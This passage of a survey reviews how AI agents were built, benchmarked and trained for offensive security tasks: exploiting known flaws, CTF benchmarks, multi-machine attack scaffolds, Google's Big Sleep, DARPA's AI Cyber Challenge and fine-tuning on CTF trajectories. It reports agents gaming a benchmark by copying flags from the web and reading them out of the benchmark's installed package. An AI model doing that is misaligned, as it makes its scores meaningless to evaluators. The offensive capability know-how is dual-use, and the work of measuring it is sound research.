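Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited one of the 15 flaws (7%). Fang and colleagues conclude that finding a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, and the result broadly supports them, since the agent failed to identify the right flaw in ten cases. But it exploited only one of the five flaws it did identify. If finding the flaw had been the only obstacle, it should have exploited about four of those five, based on its success rate with the descriptions. The descriptions must have helped with exploitation too, perhaps by specifying which component was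 at fault and under what conditions. They also gave the agent something precise to look up, and some of its successes may have depended partly on what other people had published about the same flaws.

The agent was also bad at searching. Without the description, it had to find the vulnerability itself, but it took fewer actions on average (21.3, compared with 24.3 with the description). It typically settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it, but never went back to try other types. A scaffold that made it work through different types of attack might have raised the 7% success rate, and Fang and colleagues proposed adding a planner and subagents to do this.

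In 2024, publishing a flaw therefore put unpatched systems at more risk than before, though agents still could not exploit most unpublished flaws. Fang's team estimated that each successful exploit cost $8.80 with an agent, compared with $25 for a human expert who needs half an hour.

### CTFs as benchmarks

Fifteen flaws are too few to rank models, and judging each attempt by hand is slow. CTFs provided many more tasks and automatic scoring, and later became training material. Three collections were in wide use by the end of 2024.

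| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Level | Tasks | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF (2023) | picoCTF | High school | 100 | Points set by the organisers |
| NYU CTF Bench (2024) | CSAW contests, 2017 to 2023 | University | 200 | Points set by the organisers |
| Cybench (2024) | Four contests, 2022 to 2024 | Professional | 40 | First human solve time |

InterCode-CTF established the format, in which an agent works inside an isolated container and can try many commands before submitting a flag. Its tasks were easy, and its authors took an average of three and a half minutes to solve each one. NYU CTF Bench was harder and let researchers compare agents with the human teams that had entered the same contests.

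The points in both collections reflect how difficult the organisers expected each task to be. In Cybench, Zhang and colleagues instead used the time the first human team took to solve each task during the contest, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. This measure is based on actual performance, but it includes only the fastest team's time, so it depends on who entered. Times from different contests are also not strictly comparable.

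With a single attempt of up to 15 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the tasks, GPT-4o 12.5%, and Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview 10% each. The other four models solved between 5% and 7.5%. First solve time predicted the agents' results very well. Of the tasks that had taken people 11 minutes or less, 73% were solved by at least one model, and no model solved a task that had taken longer.

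Agents solved almost none of the harder tasks, so whole-task scores revealed little about how far each agent had got. Zhang and colleagues therefore also divided the tasks into questions leading up to the flag. For example, in a task about a flawed login page, the agent has to name the file that leaks a password and the file that contains a faulty check. o1-preview answered the most questions, 46.8%, although it had solved only 10% of the tasks unaided. The questions also give away information. GPT-4o failed to name the file with the faulty check, but the next question included the name, and GPT-4o then captured the flag.

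Cybench was difficult for less than two years. TakeoverBench, a site that tracks AI capabilities, lists 55% as the top score on the public leaderboard, achieved by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 89%, and in 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved every task on every attempt. Anthropic regards the benchmark as saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes evaluators moving from staged challenges to more realistic environments. In one newer test, Vals AI's similarly named CyberBench, agents write PoCs and repairs for real bugs in open-source software.

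Measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human has remained useful longer than the 40 tasks have. In 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, was still rating models by the length of task they could complete. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies under a limit on computing, which AISI says leads to underestimates of what the models can do.

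### Flags that agents looked up or remembered

The main reason to doubt CTF scores is that the answers are public. After a contest, players publish write-ups of their solutions, often including the flag. A model's training data may include these write-ups, which researchers call contamination, or an agent with web access may find them during the test.

Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) examined both possibilities in *CTFusion*, using 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench. They first gave D-CIPHER a web search tool, and its success rate across three models rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. The logs contained 63 cases in which the agent had copied the flag from an outside source and 8 in which it had followed a published write-up. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the flags, and read the one it needed. The agent solved 62 more tasks with web search than without it,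 so the 71 cases of cheating could account for the entire gain.

In a separate experiment to test memory, Lee and colleagues instructed the ordinary D-CIPHER, with no search tool, to rely on its own reasoning and not on anything it already knew about the task. With two models, successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, a relative drop of 29%. They attribute much of this drop to remembered solutions. But a model cannot reliably ignore what it has learned when instructed to, so the true effect of memory could be larger. The instruction could also have discouraged the agent from using ordinary security knowledge, in which case the effect would be smaller.

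The agent found 71 flags and write-ups online, and the change of prompt cut success by 29%. The survey by He and colleagues merges the two experiments and wrongly reports 71 memorised flags whose removal caused the 29% drop.

Lee and colleagues also entered agents in five live contests in 2025, where no solutions existed yet. To avoid disturbing the human competitors, all the agents shared one team account, and only the first correct answer to each challenge reached the organisers. The agents averaged 6.3%, against 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Contest ratings suggest that the two sets are of broadly similar difficulty, but the ratings are coarse. Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gap is due to difficulty and how much to contamination. The three models finished in the same order on both sets, so NYU CTF Bench may still have ranked them correctly even if it inflated their scores.

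NYU CTF Bench's results had already hinted at the problem. Zhang and colleagues point out that Claude 3 beat the median human score on the 2022 finals but scored nothing on the 2023 finals, which took place after its training data ended. They chose recent tasks for Cybench to reduce this risk, and apart from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, nearly all the successes they recorded in 2024 were on tasks newer than the model's training data. The low scores of 2024 are therefore less likely to be inflated by training data than the perfect scores of 2026, when solutions to the same 40 tasks had been public for years.

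Memorization is unlikely to explain all of the later progress, because models also improved in contests with new challenges. Anthropic entered Claude in picoCTF in March 2025, and it placed 297th of 10,460 teams, but the contest was for high-school students and more than a third of the teams solved nothing. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag? (2026)* argues that the record of an agent's actions can show which flags it earned, which overall success rates cannot do. *ExploitGym* includes a check of this kind.

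### Long records

Agents of this period most often failed by losing track of earlier results in the trajectory. Deng and colleagues examined 195 unsuccessful trials with the three chat models and found 74 cases of this, followed by 55 of incorrect commands. GPT-4 lost track of earlier results in 18 cases, slightly more than the 15 in which it could not write a working exploit.

Security work produces long records because the tools produce so much text. In the one-day study, an average attempt used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens, mostly because the agent read whole web pages and terminal logs. One successful attack took 100 steps, 70 of them spent navigating a website. Early versions of GPT-4 could take in 8,000 or 32,000 tokens at a time, and a single scan for hidden web pages can return thousands of tokens.

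Deng and colleagues observed that the model gave too much weight to the most recent part of the history even when all of it fitted in the window, so a larger window would not have been enough. They also tried storing results in a database and retrieving the relevant ones, but scan results are so similar that the system often retrieved the wrong ones. *AutoPentest (2025)*, which tested a GPT-4o system on three HackTheBox machines, reports similar trouble on long runs. The agent repeated tasks and issued commands as if it were in a particular command session when it might not have been.

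Each scaffold shortened the record differently, each with a drawback. Zhang's agent kept only its instructions and its last three steps, so it lost earlier findings unless it kept copying them into its log. EnIGMA's summaries could omit details that later proved important. PentestGPT's tree kept the whole plan available but relied on the model to update it correctly. In 2024, researchers also began dividing the record among teams of agents.

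Later models handled long attempts far better. *AISI's Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and finds that performance rose with more computing per attempt and did not plateau. AISI now allows up to 50 million tokens per attempt, roughly 400 times what most models could use on a Cybench task in 2024.

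## 2024 to 2025, teams of agents and tests on real software

Teams of agents divide the work so that no single conversation has to hold the whole record. The members often run the same language model, but each has its own instructions, tools and record. In their survey of security agents, Nie and colleagues list three ways for members to share information: sending each other messages, writing to a common memory, or having one agent delegate tasks to the rest. A team can also pursue several tasks at once, according to He and colleagues. Unlike PentestGPT, these teams ran their own commands.

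### VulnBot's three roles

*VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a study of how two open Llama models failed at practice penetration tests. Of 203 failures, 42% came from losing track of earlier results, 20% from tool failures and 19% from wrong command parameters. Losing track of earlier results caused almost two thirds of the failures during reconnaissance.

VulnBot has separate agents for reconnaissance, scanning and exploitation. In each phase, a planner writes a task graph, a list of tasks that records which earlier tasks each one depends on. For example, VulnBot has to log in to a machine before it can search for files there. One module turns the next task into a command, another runs it, and the planner then judges whether the task succeeded. If it failed, the planner revises the graph but keeps the completed tasks. At the end of the phase, a summariser passes the next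 agent the findings and a note of what access VulnBot has gained so far.

Kong's team tested VulnBot on AutoPenBench, a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks, 11 of them built on real disclosed flaws. Running on the largest Llama 3.1 model, VulnBot completed 10 tasks (30.3%) at least once in five attempts. The same model without the scaffold completed three (9.09%), as did a version of PentestGPT that Kong's team had automated. GPT-4o had completed seven in the benchmark makers' own tests, which allowed 30 or 60 steps per task, compared with 15 for VulnBot.

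Counting the best of five attempts makes VulnBot look more reliable than it was. It finished 19 of its 165 individual attempts, and the bare model finished 7. Dividing the work among agents got more attempts as far as the exploitation phase, but most of them failed there, accounting for 105 of VulnBot's 146 failures.

Kong and colleagues also removed parts of the system and reran the 11 tasks based on real flaws. The full version completed 55 sub-tasks. It completed 37 without the task graph, 32 without separate roles, and 27 without the summariser, slightly fewer than the bare model's 29. Splitting up the record seems to have helped only when the agents also passed on what they had learned. The numbers are small, though, and the full system completed only three of the 11 tasks.

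In a further experiment, VulnBot broke into a practice machine called WestWild without human help, with access to a searchable store of hacking guides. If the guides described that machine, the agent may have been following their instructions. AutoPenBench provides better evidence against memorisation, because VulnBot completed one of two tasks built on flaws from 2024, which was after its models' training data ended.

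### Incalmo's planner and its programs

VulnBot's tests mostly ended with one machine, but serious intrusions usually pass through many. In the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, attackers entered through two web servers with a flaw disclosed two months earlier. They found plain-text passwords on one server and used them to reach 48 databases.

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, including one modelled on Equifax, and tested existing systems on ten of the networks. Nearly all the systems failed. The best was Claude Sonnet 4 with a command line and a prompt written with a security expert's help. Logs of this agent running on three different models showed that between 47% and 90% of its commands were irrelevant to the attack. PentestGPT stopped after at most six commands. Caldera, an established attack tool with over 1,000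 scripted actions and no language model, often attacked the machine it was running on.

Incalmo combines the two approaches. A language model plans the attack using only five kinds of task: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining extra privileges, finding information and copying data out. The model writes short programs that request these tasks, and ordinary software written by the researchers carries them out. To move to another machine, for instance, the software looks up the target's known flaws and runs a matching exploit from a library. Other software records everything the system has learned about the network and works out possible routes through it. The model can query this information as needed, so its own record stays short.

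With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo obtained at least one critical asset (important data, or full control of an important machine) in 37 of the 40 networks. The same model with only the command line and expert prompt did so in three. Incalmo succeeded in all five trials in 28 networks. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model fees. However, Incalmo obtained every critical asset in only nine networks. The planner sometimes stopped after obtaining one, without checking for other routes.

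Most of the improvement came from the software that carries out the tasks. When Singer's team limited the planner to low-level actions, such as reading a file, it failed in all ten test networks with all ten models. When language models replaced the researchers' software for all five kinds of task, Incalmo failed in all three networks tried. With that software in place, each of the ten models succeeded in six to nine of the ten networks, so the choice of model mattered relatively little, whereas it had mattered most in Fang's one-day test.

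Incalmo is therefore one of the clearest examples of a workflow agent. Its design also limits it to attacking known flaws. Singer's team built both the networks and the software that attacks them, and nobody defended the networks. The three failures have a different cause. Those cases required scanning from both inside and outside the network, and the planner did not seem to account for the possibility that the two scans could give different results.

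### Naptime and Big Sleep

VulnBot and Incalmo exploit flaws that people have already found. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches widely used software for zero-days, had been working since mid-2023 on an agent that could find new flaws itself.

Glazunov and Brand (2024), two members of the team, thought existing tests underestimated language models. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, a model received a small program and had to supply an input that would break it, in a single reply with no reasoning. Their scaffold, Naptime, instead gave the model a code browser, a debugger and a way to run Python scripts. When the model reported success, separate software checked whether the program had crashed. Naptime also ran many independent attempts at each task. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses within one attempt, but found this very inefficient. Their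 finding fits with the behavior of Fang's agent, which had stuck with one type of attack.

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo on the benchmark's buffer-overflow tests, where a full pass scores 1. With Naptime, the model scored 1.00. Google's claim of a twenty-fold improvement compares a single attempt without tools to the best of ten or more attempts with them. When both setups had 20 attempts, the score rose from 0.20 without tools to 1.00 with them, and with one attempt it rose from 0.02 to 0.71. The tools barely helped the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose score rose from 0.19 to 0.21 with 20 attempts.

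A second set of tests contained an unintended shortcut to a crash. After Glazunov and Brand removed it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with Naptime and 0.32 without, again over 20 attempts. They were cautious about both results because much of security research consists of finding the right place to look in a large system, which these tests did not require.

Later in 2024, Project Zero teamed up with Google DeepMind, and Naptime became Big Sleep. For Big Sleep's first large experiment on real code, Google Project Zero (2024) collected recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and gave the agent each change with its description. The agent then looked for related problems in the current code. Starting from past changes made the search easier. Attackers often find new flaws by looking for variants of old ones, because a programmer who made a mistake once may have made it again nearby.

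In one of these runs, the agent used the general model Gemini 1.5 Pro and found a real flaw in SQLite. SQLite identifies a table's columns by number and uses −1 as a special value for the row's identifier. One function did not account for this value when calculating a position in a block of memory, so it could write to memory before the start of the block. The agent's first test failed because it needed an extension missing from this copy of SQLite. The agent then searched the code for a substitute, built a new test around it, and crashed the program through this flaw, which was only loosely related to the change it had started from. It then correctly explained the cause.

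SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, in early October 2024, before it appeared in an official release. Project Zero believed the discovery was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The agent produced a proof of concept but no exploit, so the claim that the flaw was exploitable rested on the team's judgement of what would happen in an ordinary build.

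The team also tried to find the flaw by fuzzing and had not succeeded after 150 hours of processor time. This doesn't show that the agent was better than a fuzzer in general. SQLite's existing fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because OSS-Fuzz did not include the affected extension and another test setup used an older version of the extension. Project Zero thought a fuzzer built for the specific target would probably find at least as many vulnerabilities.

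A second SQLite flaw, in July 2025, mattered more to users. In Walker (2025), *A summer of security*, Google's president of global affairs described it as critical, known only to attackers and at risk of being exploited soon. Google's threat-intelligence staff supplied the clues that led Big Sleep to the flaw, so the agent deserves only part of the credit. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* lists its severity as 7.2 out of 10, which is high on the standard scale but below the critical range, which starts at 9. The flaw affected all versions before 3.50.2, but an attacker first needed a way to run their own database commands.

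### The AI Cyber Challenge

Project Zero had chosen SQLite because a competitor in the AI Cyber Challenge had found a less serious flaw in it earlier in 2024. The Challenge was a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. DARPA had run a similar contest from 2014 to 2016. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on the system that won the new Challenge, entrants in the earlier contest worked on simplified programs in an artificial environment. The new Challenge used real projects and required the finalists to publish their systems' code.

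Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Challenge based on the finalists' code and the organisers' records, reports that the systems ran for about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The scored tasks covered 24 C and Java projects, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. Some tasks covered a whole project and others only a recent change. The tasks contained 63 flaws, most of which the organisers had written in imitation of past flaws, so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

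A system earned up to two points for a PoC and up to six for a repair. It could earn more by correctly assessing a warning from another tool or by matching a PoC with its repair. Later submissions earned fewer points, and many wrong submissions on one task lowered the score for that task. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), teams could not intervene in their systems once the final had begun, and the organisers checked the repairs by hand afterwards.

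DARPA announced that the seven systems together had found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied repairs for 11. No single system matched these totals, and individual results varied widely. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

| Team | Design | Score | Main trouble in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | Many independent methods of finding flaws, eight repair agents | 392.8 | Produced nothing on one Java project |
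| Trail of Bits | Fixed procedures, with models only where older tools fell short | 219.4 | Stalled partway through |
| Theori | Autonomous agents working through lists of suspected flaws | 210.7 | Stalled partway through, many invalid submissions |
| Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate strategies for using language models | 153.7 | Many invalid submissions |
| Shellphish | 53 components covering every task | 135.9 | Wrong spending limit for models |
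| 42-b3yond-6ug | Mostly conventional fuzzing, with models in minor roles | 105.0 | Software bug lost most of its repair points |
| Lacrosse | Several models behind a central scheduler | 9.6 | Scheduler ran out of memory |

Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams to reliability. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive until they reached Wireshark, a network-analysis program that needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, which probably crashed their systems. Theori would have come second without its penalty for invalid submissions. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about which design finds flaws best.

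On points for PoCs alone, Team Atlanta led with 79.6, but 42-b3yond-6ug came second with 70.1 even though it used language models only for supporting work, such as writing initial inputs for its fuzzers. Every finalist ran fuzzers, and five of the seven also had language models write PoCs directly. The two methods complemented each other, since even a model's failed attempt could give a fuzzer a useful starting point. The 54 flaws therefore should not be credited to AI agents alone.

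Only one finalist fine-tuned a language model, a version of Llama that retrieved relevant code for the repair system. Otherwise the finalists used existing models and put their effort into scaffolds. Trail of Bits avoided the most advanced reasoning models because it believed cheaper ones would be good enough if experts divided the problem well. After two years, the well-funded competition had produced elaborate workflow agents but no model trained by finding or exploiting flaws.

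### ARTEMIS on a university network

The Challenge compared automated systems with one another. In December 2025, Lin, Jones and colleagues compared AI agents with people in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. Ten security professionals, six existing agents and a new agent called ARTEMIS tested a live university network of about 8,000 machines.

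ARTEMIS is also a team of agents, but it creates them as the work requires and writes instructions for each. It checks suspected vulnerabilities before reporting them. It found nine valid vulnerabilities and placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its reports were valid 82% of the time, which suggests that about two were false alarms.

Existing scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex and the agent from *Cybench*, did worse than most of the professionals, so the way ARTEMIS organised the work probably mattered. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a professional. The agents' main advantages were that they searched systematically and could pursue several leads at once. They raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces.

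The trial included only ten people on one network, and a different group might have changed the ranking. But it removes one of the main doubts about Incalmo's results, because the researchers had not built the network or chosen its flaws to suit the agent.

### Benchmarks built on past flaws

Trials on live networks are slow and hard to repeat. Benchmarks built on past flaws in real software are a compromise, since they can score an agent automatically. The scores below date from when each test was run, and newer general models and security training have since changed what agents can do.

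| Benchmark | Tasks | What the agent must do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (2025) | 40 flaws in web applications | Exploit a flaw to achieve one of eight kinds of attack | 12.5% in its paper |
| CyberGym (2025) | 1,507 flaws in 188 open-source projects | Write a PoC, given the code and a description of the flaw | 17.9% in its paper, 28.9% by February 2026 |
| CyberGym-E2E (2026) | 920 tasks based on the same collection | Find a flaw, write a PoC and repair it | 7.6% in its paper, 82.3% for repair alone |

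The 12.5% on CVE-Bench is five flaws out of 40, even when the agent had a description of each one. Fang's one-day test had a far higher rate, 87%, but its set was smaller and covered other types of software, so the 87% was probably never typical. According to He and colleagues, the agents' most common failure on CVE-Bench was not exploring enough, which accounted for 55 to 80% of unsuccessful cases. They also mention PenForge, a 2026 system that, like ARTEMIS, creates specialist agents based on what reconnaissance finds. It scored three times as high on this benchmark as an earlier team of agents.

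CyberGym's 17.9% is for the first and standard version of its task, one of four that differ in how much information the agent gets about the flaw. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* attributes the low scores on such tasks to the size of the projects, since the agent has to work out which functions matter, follow data through them and satisfy every condition needed to reach the flaw. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary software repairs, the best score at the time was 78.8%.

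CyberGym-E2E measures the steps separately. If agents repaired the flaws they found themselves at the same 82.3% rate, they found and demonstrated about 9% of the flaws. He and colleagues conclude that discovery is the main bottleneck. The Challenge had a similar repair rate, with finalists repairing 43 of the 54 planted flaws they had found, or 80%. But the finalists found 86% of the scored flaws. The two discovery rates are not directly comparable, because the flaws were different and the Challenge totals combine seven systems. Still, the gap suggests that discovery depends heavily on how much computing an agent has and whether it can use a fuzzer.

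Low scores on new benchmarks are also weak evidence about whether agents are improving, because researchers keep making the tests harder. He et al. calculate that the average best score on newly published benchmarks fell from 30% in 2023 (based on only one benchmark) to below 15% in 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, agents got much better at older tests such as Cybench.

### Limited scenarios and non-critical flaws

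Zhuo's table describes workflow agents as limited to certain scenarios, and to non-critical vulnerabilities and CTFs. By February 2026, "non-critical" was already an understatement. In 2025, Big Sleep found a high-severity flaw in software that runs almost everywhere, and attackers apparently already knew of it. The wording is still defensible if "critical" means a severity score of 9 or more, but that definition excludes much of what attackers use. For flaws that are already public, the description is clearly wrong, as Fang's one-day test had shown in 2024.

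The Challenge shows that agents and fuzzers together could find real flaws in large projects, but it is weaker evidence that those flaws were severe. Many memory errors only crash a program, and a PoC was enough to score. Big Sleep also did not have to turn either SQLite flaw into a working attack.

The description "limited scenarios" is more accurate. Big Sleep began its first search from recent code changes and its second from intelligence about attackers. The Challenge supplied ready-made programs for feeding test inputs to the code, and did not score the five projects that lacked them. Incalmo attacked undefended networks through known flaws. On PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, He and colleagues report that every agent scored zero on tasks that required bypassing a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests. ARTEMIS is the main exception, because it worked on a live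 network with no list of known flaws to start from.

Most of these limits come from how people set up the task, and a better-trained model would not remove them. An agent that needs a starting point or a test program would probably still benefit from one after security training. Training could plausibly address the mistakes agents made within the task, such as Incalmo's planner stopping after its first success or the CVE-Bench agents exploring too little. Singer and colleagues suggested further training as one way to make planners use the available information about routes through a network.

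VulnBot was a partial exception to Zhuo's complaint that workflow agents do not improve with experience. With an optional feature turned on, it stored records of successful tasks and retrieved similar ones when making a new plan. But the model itself did not change, and it could use only the few records that the search returned.

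## 2025, the first language-model agents trained on security tasks

Before language models could use tools, researchers were already training attack agents with reinforcement learning in simulated networks. These included CyberBattleSim, from Microsoft, and CybORG, from a defence-research partnership called The Technical Cooperation Program. The agents were small neural networks that had not been trained on text and chose each action from a fixed list.

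*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) describes how CybORG represents a network. Each simulated machine is a set of variables, such as whether an attacker controls it, and every move updates them. The attacker can look for machines and the services they run, exploit a service or gain privileges. In the version Tholl's team built, each machine also has a patch score between 0 and 1, which is the chance that an attack on it fails. Each attack lowers the score by 0.35 and each repair raises it by 0.3. No real program runs, so an agent can play many rounds with little computation.

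The same simplification kept these agents from being used on real systems. In CybORG, attacking the flawed image parser from the earlier example would be a single action, "exploit the image service", with some chance of success. An agent could learn when to choose that action, but not how to build a malformed file that the parser accepts. Tholl and colleagues say that nobody uses CybORG-trained agents in real operations, mainly because real attackers and defenders do not keep to predefined rules or a limited set of actions. Their own agents were defenders with six actions, three of them newly added to make the list more realistic.

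Some trained attackers ran real tools. Phung, Le and colleagues (2025), in *xOffense*, describe Raiju, which learned to perform tasks such as privilege escalation through Metasploit and succeeded more than 84% of the time in four test environments. But people still had to define the actions and describe the target by hand, and such agents usually needed substantial retraining for each new target.

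A language model doesn't need a list of possible actions, because it acts by writing a line of text, which can be any command. Blind trial and error would be hopeless with so many possible commands, but pre-training gives the model plausible first guesses. In 2025 several teams tried to improve those guesses by further training openly available models. The easiest training data to obtain was the write-ups that people publish after solving a security challenge.

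### Imitating written and simulated attempts

Write-ups usually leave out the dead ends and much of the terminal output, and an agent has to cope with both. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) filled these gaps by having one language model play the contestant and another simulate the terminal. The contestant model saw only what a real entrant would see. The terminal model also had the write-up and the flag, which helped it invent plausible output, and it could add a short hint when the contestant model kept making mistakes. Without hints, the contestant model seldom reached the flag.

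The team started from 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 challenges, excluding the contests its test challenges came from. It generated three attempts of up to 40 turns for each write-up. It kept an attempt only if it ended in the right flag, followed the required format and was consistent with the write-up, as judged by another model. It also applied a length limit. This left 9,464 attempts, about half of the 18,564 that three per write-up would produce.

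Zhuo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, on these trajectories. With one attempt per task, the 32-billion-parameter version solved 71 of 323 tasks (22.0%) from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench before training and 108 (33.4%) after. The improvement depended on the variety of challenges in the training set. On InterCode-CTF, the 14-billion-parameter version scored 60.4% before training, 58.2% after training on a tenth of the challenges, and 73.6% after training on all of them.

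The trained model also beat DeepSeek-V3, the much larger model that had simulated both the contestant and the terminal, and which solved 30.3% of the same tasks by itself. The recorded attempts used for training were better than DeepSeek-V3 could have produced alone, because the simulated terminal had been given the answer and helped the contestant. The attempts also followed the format of EnIGMA's scaffold, and the tests used a modified version of that scaffold, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. On Cybench, the hardest of the three sets, DeepSeek-V3 was still well ahead, solving 27.5% of tasks against the trained model's 17.5%.

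Zhuo's team also tested two models that other researchers had trained to repair software. The smaller one solved nothing, and the larger one solved 12.7%, compared with 23.2% for a general model of the same size and family. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skill does not transfer to security. The smaller model's score is weak evidence for this, because that model had largely stopped following instructions. After Cyber-Zero training, the larger software model reached 26.3%, close to the 27.9% that the general model reached with the same training. Earlier training in software repair therefore gave no advantage. This matters for the argument that security agents will develop as software agents did, although the training methods may still transfer.

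xOffense applied imitation to whole machines. Phung and colleagues collected write-ups for more than 1,000 practice machines on TryHackMe, HackTheBox and VulnHub, and converted them into questions and answers with machine-written reasoning. They added the instruction data behind WhiteRabbitNeo and fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the result.

They could afford this because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights W fixed and learns a small correction:

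W′ = W + αAB

Here A and B are thin matrices and α sets the size of the correction. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000 numbers to learn instead of 16.8 million.

Phung's team put the model into a scaffold developed from VulnBot. xOffense is therefore a workflow agent with a fine-tuned model, and comparing it with the untrained model in the same scaffold isolates the effect of training. On AutoPenBench, the untrained model completed 10 of the 33 tasks, as many as the far larger Llama 3.1 had completed in VulnBot. The fine-tuned model completed 24, including six of the 11 tasks built on real flaws, compared with three for the untrained model. It was also more consistent, completing 61% of sub-tasks across all five runs, compared with 23% before training.

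The results on the paper's second benchmark are less convincing. Its machines come from VulnHub, one of the sites that supplied the training write-ups, so the model may have trained on solutions to the machines it then attacked. The largest gains were on two of these machines, WestWild and Victim1. AutoPenBench is less exposed to this problem, although the real vulnerabilities it includes, such as Heartbleed and Log4Shell, have been written about extensively.

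### Fine-tuning on verified successes

Cyber-Zero does not show that any of its recorded commands would have worked on a real machine. For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues had agents attack running programs and kept only the attempts that captured the flag. They took the 658 challenges from an archive that Arizona State University maintains for teaching. The challenges came from 50 competitions held between 2011 and 2025, and more than a third were about cryptography.

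Each challenge needs its own working environment, with the right software versions, files and network services, and an experienced person can take up to an hour to set one up. The team had DeepSeek-V3 write the configuration files instead, which took about half a second per challenge on average. An automatic check then tested whether each environment started and responded on the network, and 650 of the 658 challenges passed in all three rounds of generation. The team also tried a tenth of the challenges by hand.

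DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder could each attempt a challenge six times, with up to 40 turns per attempt. Together they solved 274 challenges and produced 1,006 successful trajectories, about 13% of all attempts if both models made all six attempts at every challenge. The team removed duplicates and overlong records, and kept at most two trajectories per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate. It then fine-tuned the same Qwen3 models as before on the remaining 486 trajectories.

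| Test | Tasks | Qwen3-32B | After CTF-Dojo | After Cyber-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 65.9% | 83.5% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.7% | 10.4% | 13.5% |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All | 323 | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

With about a twentieth as many trajectories, CTF-Dojo came within five flags of Cyber-Zero. Real attempts seem to be more useful for training than simulated ones. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 71.4% on InterCode-CTF after training on the 486 real trajectories, but only 58.2% after training on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, which would be roughly 950 simulated trajectories. The two sets cover different challenges, so verification may not fully explain the difference. Quantity still mattered for the smallest model, which averaged 18.9% after CTF-Dojo and 23.2% after Cyber-Zero.

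The training collection includes challenges from three of the CSAW contests that NYU CTF Bench draws on (2017, 2020 and 2021), so results on that benchmark also warrant some caution. Zhuo and colleagues report removing every task that appears in the tests, but the remaining challenges may share authors and style with the test tasks.

The paper credits hints and varied environments most, and its evidence for both concerns the collection of attempts. For the hints, the team matched 252 public write-ups to 150 of the challenges, deleted the flags and put a write-up into the agent's instructions. Across six models, the average number of challenges solved rose from 168 to 217. Weaker models gained most in relative terms. Qwen3-14B went from 12.9% to 21.1%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 30.4% to 33.9%.

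The team then deleted the write-up from each trajectory before training. This prevents the trained model from depending on hints, but could leave trajectories in which the agent goes straight to the right idea for no visible reason. Two of the researchers checked a fifth of the trajectories for copied or paraphrased hints. The comparison shows that hints produce more training data, but not whether that data trains a better model than the same number of unaided successes.

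The team varied the environments between attempts by changing details such as port numbers, file locations and installed packages, and by adding irrelevant code. After four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder had solved 211 challenges with this variation and 169 without it, and DeepSeek-V3 had solved 217 with it and 156 without. Zhuo and colleagues give two explanations. The one that seems more likely to account for much of the gain is that some of the automatically written configurations were faulty, and generating a new one gave the agent another chance at a working challenge. The other is that variation prevents agents from overfitting, or relying on accidental features of one environment, but neither model learned anything between attempts in this comparison.

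The team tested only one part of the training method, the choice of teacher, by comparing trained models. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with Qwen3-Coder as its only teacher, 31.3% with only DeepSeek-V3 and 31.9% with both.

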